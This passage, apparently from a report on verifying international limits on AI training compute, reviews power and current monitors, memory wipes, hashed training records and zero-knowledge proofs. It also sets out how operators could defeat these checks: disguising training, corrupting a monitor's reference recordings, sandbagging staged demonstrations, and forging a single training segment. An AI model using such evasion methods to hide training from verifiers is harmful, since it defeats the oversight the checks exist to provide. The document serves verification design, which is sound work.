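The result is a fraction of the chip's capacity in the declared format over the period, and the 0.26 reflects uncertainty about overhead. Hidden work also has to fit into the remaining time. That limits it to 2 × (1 − h) if it uses 8-bit arithmetic, which the A100 performs twice as fast. The two limits are equal when h is 0.42, so in the worst case the meter cannot rule out hidden work of 1.16, or 116% of the chip's capacity in the declared format.

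That is a cautious upper bound, and no real program may be able to reach it. Kimpson and colleagues also ran disguised workloads that used the same total energy as honest ones, and these hid work equal to as much as 41% of capacity. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. More information lowers the upper bound:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper bound on hidden work, as a share of capacity |
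|---|---|
| Power reading and number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also re-runs the declared work, knowing the chip's clock speed | 0.34 |
| Also assumes that hidden work costs as much energy as two tested pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
| Also assumes that the chip never cools to its lowest idle power | 0.059 |

Unless the verifier knows the clock speed, re-running the work helps very little and the bound stays near 1. Verifiers do not yet have a usable way to confirm that speed. The two lowest figures also depend on what a cheater would choose to run, which a verifier can only guess. Kimpson and colleagues did not extend the calculation to many chips. Even if 0.059 held for every chip in the declared hall, hidden work could equal the full output of about 1,200 chips.

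### Recognising training by its pattern

Training draws current in a repeating pattern that a total energy figure doesn't capture. The chips process a batch of data, update the weights and start again, and the current rises and falls with each cycle. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded this current on one Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 different models. They then fitted a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort recordings. It distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for model families it had not seen.

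Unfamiliar disguises were harder to detect. The detection rate for one kind fell to between 48% and 88%, although a second test that looked for individual weight updates restored it to at least 98%. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes work by Rahman and Tajdari that reached 98% accuracy across nine types of GPU, but their detection rate fell to 43% against a similar disguise. They also used readings from the chips, which an operator could falsify.

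A classifier of this kind needs examples of cheating, and it may fail when a cheater uses a new method. Scher and Thiergart suggested recording the signature of permitted work and treating any departure from it as suspicious, and Kimpson later tested that idea.

### Kimpson's experiment

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 in 62 runs. The sensor was a Rogowski coil, a loop that clamps around a cable and detects changes in the current inside it. Permitted work was idling and the two stages of serving a language model, which are reading a prompt and generating the reply. Prohibited work included undisguised training and training disguised in five ways: alternating it with serving, running both at once, varying the timing, padding the work, and capping the power.

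Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and described the shape of the signal in each with 25 numbers. A one-class model, trained only on permitted work, then scored how unusual each window was. The alarm threshold was the score exceeded by 5% of windows from separate recordings of permitted work.

The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including every window in which training and serving ran at once. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of the windows in which the GPU was generating replies and 0.1% of idle ones.

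To test continuous monitoring, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, in ordinary serving. An alarm began when the model flagged three of five consecutive windows. The recording cut four episodes short, and the monitor detected all the other 188. An alarm was already on when 47 of these began, and the median delay for the remaining 141 was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. All the episodes alternated training with serving, and Kimpson did not test the monitor on the other disguises.

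The results depended on the reference, meaning the recordings of permitted work. Some of these recordings taught the model what was normal, and others set the threshold. Kimpson altered each part in turn:

| Reference | Hidden training | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes detected | One false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Only reply generation recorded | An alarm was already on at the start of 164 episodes | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
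| Model learned only reply generation, but idling helped set the threshold | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |
| Training made up about 5% of the threshold recordings | None of the hardest disguised run detected | No extra alarms |
| Training made up 7% of the model's examples | None of a separate, undisguised training run detected | No extra alarms |

A missing recording can set off the alarm almost constantly, so the verifier notices at once. But a corrupt reference can make the monitor miss hidden training while appearing to work perfectly. The operator controls the chips during the recording, so corrupting the reference at that stage would be an obvious way to cheat.

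The verifier can test the monitor by running some known training and checking whether the monitor flags it. This test would have exposed the monitor that missed all 188 episodes, because it flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training. But when training had contaminated the threshold recordings, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training while missing the hardest disguised run. The test therefore has to use training that is as well disguised as any the verifier hopes to catch. Kimpson also advises verifiers to witness the reference recordings and spread them over several sessions. In a smaller check, a monitor using a reference recorded on one day wrongly flagged 29% of reply generation on other days.

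### From one GPU to a data centre

Kimpson used a model with 168 million weights on one GPU, while frontier training spreads far larger models over thousands of chips. The experiment did not test a sensor on a shared cable, which would measure the combined current of several GPUs. Companies also serve many models to customers whose demand changes by the hour, and the reference would have to cover all of this variation. No one adjusted the disguises to fool this detector, and the margin was still thin. The threshold was 0.629, and the hardest disguised run scored as low as 0.658, while a few windows of permitted work scored as high as 0.68.

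With one sensor per GPU and one false alarm per sensor every 8.8 hours, the hall of 20,000 GPUs would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. The rate per sensor is uncertain because the monitor ran during permitted reply generation for less than half an hour on the test day. It raised no alarms in that time, which is statistically compatible with a rate as high as 6.3 an hour.

An alarm means only that the work differs from the declaration. During undeclared ordinary computing unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Cankaya points out that a failed check does not show whether the cause was cheating, a random hardware error or a bug in the checking software. The check deters less if a cheater can plausibly blame a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a violation. The parties would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate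 failed checks.

The best evidence at a larger scale comes from a simulation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham adapted a model of power demand that other researchers built to study electricity grids. Their simulated data centre runs one dominant workload over a background of smaller training jobs. Their detector could find training hidden within declared serving. The result is a good reason to try the method in a real data centre, where the background may be much less regular than in the model.

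### Limits on data flow

Instead of trying to recognise training, the parties could obstruct it with the slow connections between groups of chips that Scher and Thiergart propose. For a model with a trillion weights, one update to the weights in 8-bit numbers is 10¹² bytes. At 10 megabytes per second, sending it would take:

10¹² / 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

A large training run needs many thousands of updates. The same connection could carry thousands of pages of text every second. Scher and Thiergart consider such limits especially promising because existing technology would need only minor changes, and inspectors would need to see the cables but not the operator's code.

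The main threat is again distributed training. Researchers are developing methods that compress the updates or send them less often, so a limit that is strict enough today may become too loose. A service that generates video would also need a faster connection than one that generates text, which would leave more room for training.

### Clearing memory

Slow connections do not stop a group of chips from training on its own and storing the result. Periodic clearing of memory would remove anything that the operator had not been able to send out. samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes a method from Amodo Design, the company that hosted the GPU in Kimpson's experiment:

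1. The verifier sends a short starting value, from which the operator's machine calculates enough numbers to fill its memory.
2. The verifier asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations and sets a time limit too short for the machine to recalculate them.
3. If the answers are right and on time, the numbers must already have been in memory, which leaves no room for other data.

All the devices have to be full at the same moment. Otherwise the operator could move data from one to another during the clearing.

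Amodo tested the method on hardware with H200 GPUs and scaled the results to a server with Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. Clearing the working memory would take an estimated 43 minutes. Clearing 15 terabytes of disk storage as well could raise this to more than 24 hours, because the disks cannot sustain their advertised speed. A one-terabyte drive rated at 4,000 megabytes per second averaged about 160 and took around 1 hour 35 minutes to fill. Writing to several drives in parallel might shorten the process, and samdorey also suggests keeping disks out of the servers.

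The program that clears the memory takes up some of it, so it cannot clear all of it. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer with 2 gigabytes of memory, Amodo cleared more than 1,900 megabytes. It expects to leave less than 1 gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes) uncleared on the larger system, but has not yet shown this. Network switches also have memory, and disks contain spare storage that ordinary software cannot reach.

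Clearing works best when combined with a limit on data flow. A 43-minute clearing each day would use 3% of the chips' time. Between clearings, a connection limited to 10 megabytes per second could send out about 860 gigabytes, slightly less than a full copy of a model with a trillion 8-bit weights. If each clearing took 24 hours, even a weekly one would use a seventh of the chips' time, which few operators would accept.

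### Which tools are ready

Inspections, cameras and record-keeping could start now if governments agreed to them. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they examined would need years of research. But they thought engineers could design and test, in under two years, a secure processor that owners could add to existing chips to record or restrict the chips' activity. Kimpson and colleagues reported in 2026 that tamper-resistant readings from a chip's own sensors did not yet exist.

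Cankaya wants a system built from parts already on sale, so that the parties could install it within weeks or months. It should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The draft assumes that cameras, sensors or guards would watch the equipment at all times, because nobody can yet guarantee that seals alone would stop a capable state. The system would also use several overlapping checks, since a cheater would have to get past all of them every time to stay hidden.

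### What the checks establish about capacity

A reliable chip count alone puts an upper limit on training compute. At peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the 20,000 chips in the declared hall could perform at most 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Accounting for how chip time is used, with help from sensors and limits on data flow, could bring that limit closer to what the party actually used for training. It could also reveal a switch to 8-bit numbers or a rise in utilisation.

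None of these checks measures what an operation achieves, so a gain in algorithmic efficiency could leave every reading unchanged. In an extreme case among Kimpson's recordings, the GPU ran every step of training but discarded every update, so the model learned nothing. The monitor flagged every window of that run, just as it did when the updates took effect.

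## What a demonstration on demand can prove

A successful demonstration proves that a party can do at least what it showed, but doesn't rule out that it can do more. If a company trains a model to an agreed performance with 10²³ FLOP while inspectors watch, the inspectors learn that 10²³ FLOP is enough, but the company may have a better method that needs only 10²² FLOP. An agreement to restrain training depends on an upper limit on the company's capacity, and the demonstration provides only a lower limit.

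Software testers have the same difficulty. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), quoted in *Verification, Feedback, and Learning* (2026), that testing can reveal bugs but can never prove that a program has none. This was less of a problem for weapons exhibitions, because nobody can temporarily shorten a missile for an inspection.

### Exaggerating and holding back

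The lower limit is enough when the verifier suspects a party of exaggerating. A state might claim more capacity than it has, either to impress a rival or to win a larger allowance in negotiations that start from current capacity. If it claims a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency but can show only a twofold one, the verifier credits it with only the twofold gain, so the state has every reason to do its best in the demonstration.

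A party that wants to look weaker has the opposite incentive. Suppose an agreement limits each run to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute. A party that declares a threefold software gain is allowed only 10²⁶ FLOP of actual compute. A party that hides the same gain can use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and get three times the permitted effective compute. To pass a demonstration, it only has to perform badly, which is easy. Most of the worry about declared software changes concerns parties that want to look weaker.

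### A staged test of a new recipe

The most direct way to demonstrate a software gain is to train models with the old and new recipes at several small scales and extend the trend to a large run. A recipe is everything that determines how a model learns, including its design, its data and the settings of the training program. The old recipe comes from the party's baseline declaration.

The party trains one model with each recipe at each of 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP. The verifier chooses the text used to measure the loss. The table gives the loss above the lowest level any model could reach.

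| Training compute | Loss, old recipe | Loss, new recipe | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2.000 | 1.963 | 1.5 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.800 | 1.752 | 1.8 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.620 | 1.564 | 2.2 |

The efficiency ratio is the compute-equivalent gain of the new recipe over the old one. With the old recipe, ten times more compute cuts the loss by 10%. Fitting a curve to that pattern gives:

**efficiency ratio = (old loss / new loss)^21.9**

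Because the exponent is large, an error of less than half a percent in the losses changes the ratio by 10%.

The ratio grows by a factor of 1.2 with each tenfold increase in compute. If that continues for another five steps, the ratio in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP will be:

2.16 × 1.2⁵ ≈ 5.4

Now suppose that each of the three measured ratios has a standard error of 10%. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error of the fitted line, x tenfold steps away from the middle test, is:

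**10% × √(1/3 + x²/2)**

The error grows almost in proportion to the distance:

| Size of run | Predicted efficiency ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 2.2 | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 3.1 | 2.1 to 4.7 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.7 | 2.2 to 6.4 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 5.4 | 2.4 to 12 |

The six training runs would take 100 H100s about 15 hours at 40% utilisation. Adding tests at 10²² and 10²³ FLOP would narrow the last range to between 4.0 and 7.3, but the same chips would need about 64 days. Even the narrower range depends on the trend staying straight. If the ratio stopped growing at 10²² FLOP, it would be 2.6 in the large run, and the three original tests could not have revealed this.

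### How a party could show an inferior recipe

The verifier can protect the old recipe from tampering, because the party handed it over at the start. But the verifier has never seen the party's best new recipe, so the party can leave out an ingredient, train on worse data or choose slightly wrong settings.

Suppose the party removes the ingredient that makes the gain grow with scale. The three ratios are then all 1.5, so the verifier predicts 1.5 for 10²⁶ FLOP as well. Although no measurement is falsified, this prediction is less than a third of the true figure. Repeating the measurements only makes the verifier more confident in it.

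The verifier could try other settings itself, which would expose poor tuning and raise the lower limit. But it cannot add an ingredient it doesn't know about. Choosing when to test doesn't help much either, because the party can keep the inferior recipe ready at all times.

### Using records of real training runs

A demonstration can use records of past training runs instead of a staged test. If a company has trained its main product with its best recipe, the records of that run contain the recipe. To make its capacity look smaller, the company would have to falsify the records or train the product with an inferior recipe. The second option would leave it with a worse product, whereas doing badly in a staged test would do it almost no harm.

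The records need protection against later editing, which cryptographic hashes can provide. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Anyone with the file can repeat the calculation, but nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash. With a suitable scheme, nobody can feasibly work out the file from its hash either. A party can therefore commit to the contents of a file without showing them by handing over its hash.

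A training run can use hashes as follows:

1. The party divides the run into segments. For each one it hashes the starting weights, the code, the data and the final weights. The final weights of one segment are the starting weights of the next.
2. It sends the hashes to the verifier during the run.
3. Once the hashes are fixed, the verifier picks segments at random.
4. The party produces the files for those segments, which must match the hashes.
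5. A computer re-runs each segment from its starting weights and checks that it ends with the recorded ones.

The order matters. If the party knew the sample before it committed, it could prepare honest records for those segments and invent the rest.

Hashes alone don't prove that the work took place when the party claims. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, warn that a party could produce a consistent set of commitments for computations its cluster never ran. They therefore want an independent witness, such as a network tap, to record hashes of what the machines send each other.

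### The steps in MIRI's low-trust system

Cankaya's network taps are part of a larger system that applies this approach between rival states. It is "low-trust" because neither side has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya follows one customer request to an AI model through the system:

1. A tap on the cable that leaves a group of AI servers hashes all the traffic, without recognising what the traffic contains.
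2. An optical splitter sends the same hashes to both sides. The declaring party recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap is not leaking anything else.
3. The party keeps the original data and writes a manifest, which lists the job behind each group of hashes.
4. Later, the verifier names some of the hashes in a challenge. The challenge travels over a link that physically carries signals in only one direction.
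5. The party puts the matching data into a sealed facility at its own data centre, with the details needed to repeat the job.
6. Inside, each side's own computer reassembles the data, checks it against the hashes and the manifest, and re-runs the job.
7. Software checks whether the job followed the rules, for example whether it used an approved model.
8. The computers compare their verdicts. Only a result on which they agree leaves the facility, and if nothing is wrong, the result may be just the list of challenged hashes.

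If the party cannot produce data that match a hash, it has failed the challenge. If the data match but the re-run gives a different result, the parties have to investigate. If the computers produce results that differ from each other, no results are released.

Training is harder to cover than customer requests. The taps would have to surround the entire training cluster or read the traffic between its servers. That traffic is so heavy that the verifier would probably have to sample it. In a discussion of the draft, Cankaya recommended starting with customer requests and relying on audits of finished models until the methods for covering training are ready. Under this approach, a verifier would learn about a better training method only after the party had used it.

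### How many segments to check

Let f be the share of segments with false records. One random pick misses them with probability 1 − f, and n independent picks all miss them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

**1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

As with missing chips, if 1% of the segments are false, 300 samples have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. If 0.1% are false, 300 samples have only a 26% chance, and the verifier needs about 3,000 to reach 95%. The number of samples needed depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the run.

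Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a million equal segments:

| Share of false segments | Compute behind those segments | Samples for a 95% chance | Compute to re-run the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10²⁴ FLOP | 300 | 0.03% of the run |
| 0.1% | 10²³ FLOP | 3,000 | 0.3% of the run |
| 0.001% | 10²¹ FLOP | Up to 300,000 | Up to 30% of the run |

Sampling works well against a large fraud. The last row is a problem because 10²¹ FLOP can be enough to develop a new training method. A party could hide research on that scale in ten false segments, and a verifier would have to repeat a large part of the run to be fairly sure of finding one. Each check would take less compute if the segments were smaller, as Cankaya notes.

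The formula also assumes that a party spreads its false records across many segments. But a party could secretly train a stronger model with a better recipe, then insert the finished weights into the record of the declared run. This requires only one false segment, where the weights jump from the declared run's to the stronger model's. If the record has a million segments, 300 random samples would have a 0.03% chance of including it. The verifier should also check the segments with the largest changes in weights or loss.

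Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021 for developers who had to prove that they had trained a model themselves, for instance in an ownership dispute. The developer saved the weights at intervals, together with the order of the training data, and a verifier repeated the largest updates. GPUs did not reproduce the results exactly, so the verifier had to accept small differences. Other researchers soon used that tolerance to forge records with less compute than honest training takes. Newer schemes keep the idea but rely more on exact reproduction and on commitments made during the training run.

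### Getting the same result twice

Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of an addition can change its result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among many small processors, and if they finish in a different order when the training is repeated, the total may differ slightly. Over thousands of training steps, the weights from the two runs drift apart.

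Cankaya thinks a party can avoid most of this by fixing the order of the sums and recording the conditions of each job. The record would include the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided between chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. For customer requests, only the last of these changes from moment to moment.

A reader of the draft objected that exact reproduction fails if any software component is unpredictable, and that any update can cause this without anyone noticing. Cankaya replied that common programs for running models already give identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for customer requests but not for training, where each step depends on the weights from earlier steps.

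Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that making the training of a model with 7 billion weights exactly reproducible on eight H100s slowed it by between 1.6% and 8.2%. Training larger models often requires splitting each layer among several chips. In that case, the existing reproducible settings reduce the speed of communication between the chips by 64–89%, and avoiding the loss would require writing special code.

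Storage is another burden. Each saved copy of a model with 405 billion weights takes about 810 gigabytes, so saving one at every step for 100 steps takes 81 terabytes. A party could save copies less often and recompute the steps in between, if it could reproduce them exactly.

A rule requiring reproducible training would also affect research. Engineers improve utilisation by changing the low-level code that handles these sums, and each change would need a new check before a verifier could rely on it. The party might reasonably complain that the demonstration was slowing the improvements it was supposed to declare.

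### Whose computers do the re-running

A computer that re-runs a segment has access to the code, data and weights. The verifier may suspect that a computer belonging to the declaring party reports false matches, while the declaring party may suspect the verifier of using its own computer to steal secrets.

Commercial systems often put the work in a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that is supposed to keep even the machine's owner out. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses one for customers who pay a provider to adapt a model to their needs. The provider records hashes for blocks of the work, and the customer re-runs selected blocks inside an enclave. Both sides must trust the company that made the processor, which a rival state is unlikely to do.

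Cankaya wants at least three separate computer systems in the sealed facility, one trusted by the party, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They should come from different suppliers, so that one hidden flaw cannot affect them all. For the heavy calculations, each side can still use fast commercial chips that it doesn't trust. A small, simple device that it does trust gives these chips the inputs but not the party's claimed result, so a compromised chip cannot just copy that result.

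If two computers produce different results, the parties can settle the dispute without repeating the whole job. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol for two servers, at least one of which is honest, that narrows the disputed part of the computation step by step. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. If each step halved the disputed part, about 40 steps would reduce a trillion operations to one, which almost any machine could check.

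The risk of leaks is greater for training methods than for models. A hidden transmitter sending 1,000 bits per second would need about 250 years to send a trillion 8-bit weights, but only 24 seconds to send a one-page description of a new method (3,000 characters of 8 bits each). Cankaya thinks it is much easier to keep hidden transmissions below thousands of bits per second than to eliminate them, but warns that even a few bits could matter inside the sealed facility. A deliberate computer failure can also leak a bit, so the parties would need to agree on how many failures are acceptable.

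### Limiting the size of each job

A verifier may care more about whether a cluster trained a frontier model than about what exactly it did. In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose ruling out frontier training by showing that the work consists of many small, separate jobs, each of which takes in little data, sends out little data and uses little compute. The developer would not have to reveal confidential information. Reuter and colleagues argue that serving customers naturally fits this pattern and that frontier training cannot.

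A very long customer request of a million tokens (pieces of text) takes up about 2 megabytes. A model with a trillion weights needs about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to read it, at two operations per weight for each token. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes roughly 50 million times as much computation.

A party could try to split the run into jobs that each stay below the compute limit. But each job would have to start from the previous job's updated weights, and a trillion weights at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, a million times more data than the customer request. Storing the weights in the cluster between jobs would not help, because the verifier requires each job to be reproducible from a fixed set of starting files and its own small input.

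This approach produces an upper limit on the training that a party's known chips did during the period, which a staged test cannot do. If the protocols work as intended, the party could show, without an inspector having to read its code, that those chips did no frontier training. The limit does not measure how well the chips could train a model next month. The proof is also aimed at frontier runs, so the limits would have to be much tighter to exclude small experiments with new methods.

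### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Here the statement might be that the committed code turned the committed starting weights into the committed final weights. The declaring party produces the proof on its own computers, and the verifier checks the mathematics without needing a machine with access to the private information.

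Producing the proof takes far more computing than the work it describes. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. At 40% utilisation, the chip could have done the processing in about half a second. Checking a proof takes much less computing than producing one. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), proving one training step took between 17 and 31 seconds, depending on the settings, while a laptop verified the smaller proof in under a hundredth of a second. But that system adjusts only a small set of extra weights, so its proofs are much easier to produce than proofs of full training.

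Proving only a random sample of customer requests keeps the amount of computation manageable. Cankaya imagines a company with 200,000 GPUs that serves 17 billion requests a day. If it reserved 100 GPUs for proofs at zkLLM's speed, it could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, he expects each proof to take about ten times as much GPU time.

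The same approach is still too expensive for training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a training run takes about 500,000 times as much computing as the training. If the verifier sampled 300 of a million segments, the proofs would cost:

300 / 1,000,000 × 500,000 = 150 times the original run

To keep the compute for proofs to 1% of the training run's, each of the 300 samples could cover only about one fifteen-billionth of the run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* points out that training can tolerate slower proofs because it happens less often, but that doesn't help when the proofs need this much compute.

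Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a different design could avoid most of the extra computation. The party would hash intermediate results while it trains. When the verifier challenges a step, the party repeats it on its own GPUs and feeds the results into a proof program. The program checks that they match the earlier hashes and then tests randomly chosen calculations, so it doesn't have to repeat the whole step. The design would also handle the rounded arithmetic that GPUs use, which earlier systems replaced with a different kind.

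They estimate that this would add about 2–10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs, and that a working prototype would take about three years. Nobody has built such a system. The first version would cover pre-training but not mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning (training on trial and feedback) or runs spread over several data centres. Many frontier developers now rely on at least one of these, so it might not apply to the runs that a verifier most wanted to check.

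*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only the outcome of training. It certifies a finished model with a single evaluation, so the proof takes much less computation, and the amount does not rise with the number of training steps. But it has the same weakness as a staged test, because a party can certify how well one model performs while keeping a better one to itself.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that researchers have been closing the technology's speed gap for customer requests over the past two years. It still lists evidence about training, including how much compute a run used, as a direction for future research.

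### Which claims become checkable

With recomputation or a practical zero-knowledge proof, a verifier could confirm that a declared run used the stated code. The verifier could also confirm the stated amount of compute, if the parties agreed what to count. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because they repeated some calculations to save memory. A developer could honestly report either figure, so the parties would have to agree which one to use.

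The check also has to go back to the beginning of training. Otherwise, a party could start a declared run with weights already trained in a much larger, undeclared run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would require a separate proof for the starting point. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure processors that attach a receipt to every intermediate result, recording how much computing went into it. A verifier could follow the receipts back to the random numbers with which training begins and add up all the compute behind a model. This would need new hardware and careful bookkeeping to avoid counting the same work twice.

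| Claim | Evidence | How far a verifier could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The new recipe is at least as good as declared | Staged test | Well at the tested scale, poorly for a much larger run |
| A declared run used the stated code and compute | Committed records and recomputation | In principle; the methods are more mature for customer requests than for training |
| Known chips did no frontier training | Limits on the size of each job | In principle, if the new protocols withstand attack |
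| The party has no better recipe | None | Not at all |

These records cannot settle the last claim. A hash proves that a file existed when the party committed to it, but not that the party has no other files. Even if a verifier demanded commitments to every research note and experiment, it could not detect an idea that nobody had written down.

Sampling records makes it less valuable to hold back a better recipe. If a party uses the recipe in a large declared run, the recipe is in the committed code, and recomputation can confirm it. To keep the recipe secret, the party has to leave it out of its largest declared runs, disguise it in false records that a sample might expose, or use it on chips the verifier doesn't know about.

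## What could still be concealed

A party could conceal training capacity by leaving chips out of its declaration, spreading a training run over many small sites, misreporting what its declared chips do, or keeping a better training method secret. Outsiders can roughly estimate hidden hardware, but they have much less evidence about secret software, which multiplies what the hardware can do.

### Undeclared chips

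Smuggling gives the best idea of how many chips can go missing. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's, and is about as much computing power as the American developer xAI had at the time.

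Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach this figure. The first started from the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists had traced out of legal channels. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The rough agreement is reassuring, but both methods depend on a guess at how much smuggling stays hidden. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of the smuggling had come to light, with a range from 10% to 80%.

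The smugglers were evading American export controls, which China never agreed to, so this was not cheating on a treaty. Beijing might declare all these chips under an agreement, but if it wanted to leave some out, it would have a large stock to choose from, and outsiders would not know the exact size of that stock. *The H20 Problem*, by the Washington think tank IFP, describes how the Chinese company Huawei used shell companies to buy over two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon inside a processor. The US government found out only afterwards.

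*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists evidence that a government could collect without the other side's permission, including satellite and thermal images, electricity use, customs records and suspicious payments. If a region imported far more chips than its declared halls needed, the verifier would have reason to investigate. Electricity data may reveal only large violations. Wasil and colleagues consider no single method foolproof and recommend combining several, so that each can catch some of what the others miss.

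A verifier also needs to know a country's total computing capacity before it can say what share it has found. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* stresses how much estimates of China's total vary, and calls for American monitoring of cloud companies to improve them. Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips alone spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about two-thirds of its central estimate of China's total.

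### How much Plan A would leave hidden

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, estimates how much could stay hidden under a strict agreement. In the scenario, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through manufacturers' customer records, and move almost all of them into licensed data centres that the other country can audit.

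Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author wrote some of the Plan A scenario, puts the share of existing chips that would be found at about 98.5%. It applies the same percentage to China and concludes that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were monitored.

That step is doubtful, because the project's own range refers to the whole world's chips. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* quotes the relevant passage. It estimates that a Chinese diversion effort could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with 80% confidence. On Epoch AI's figures for 2025, China had about 9% of the world's compute. As a share of China's own chips, the upper end of the range would then be:

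1.4% / 9% ≈ 15%

Even the optimistic 0.1% of the world's chips would be about 1% of China's. China's share may change before a deal, but a search that finds 98.5% of the world's chips could still miss much more than 1.5% of one country's.

The commenter gives the median for a secret project as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, these could perform:

1,500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP

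That is 15 times what a company with 100,000 H100s could do in the same period. The project is small only compared with the rest of the scenario, in which the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029.

The estimates assume that the United States carries out the plan competently, that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that the United States gets no "unambiguous" evidence of a violation, though it might still have strong suspicions. The 1.5 million figure does not account for the chance that someone discovers the project later. In the follow-up post, the AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

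The same commenter argued that a secret project of this size would be too dangerous to accept. The commenter assumed that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which one H100 can match. On that assumption, a team that found a method as efficient as the brain could run more than a million copies. A reply countered that covert projects gain access to published methods but not to chips. For this reason the scenario lets compute grow while it holds back new algorithms. The commenter then asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the methods that everyone else had agreed not to pursue, a question that verifiers cannot answer by counting chips.

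Kokotajlo has also argued that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with him. He estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that their owners could declare. His argument depends on the open projects continuing to grow. If an agreement froze them, a slow covert project would eventually catch up.

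### Training spread over many small sites

Monitoring large data centres becomes less useful as distributed training improves. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes Google DeepMind work that made such training about 100 times more bandwidth-efficient.

The 32,000 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would fit into seven sites with 5,000 chips each, each too small for satellites to detect reliably. The median secret project in Plan A would fill 300 such sites and draw about 1,500 megawatts. So satellites could miss a single large run spread across small sites, but the full project would need hundreds of power connections, and many people would have to know about them.

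Sites of this size may already exist for legitimate reasons. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI has warned that many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. Even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who is using it, because AI companies rent chips from cloud providers under agreements that are sometimes secret. The verifier would need rental records or access to the sites' network connections to find out whether they were working together.

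Spreading a training run across sites reduces its performance by an amount that is still uncertain. Slower connections between sites could leave chips idle, and a method that works for one kind of model may work badly for another. A verifier would be unwise to rely on this loss, because researchers have commercial reasons to reduce it.

### Declared chips reported under the wrong purpose

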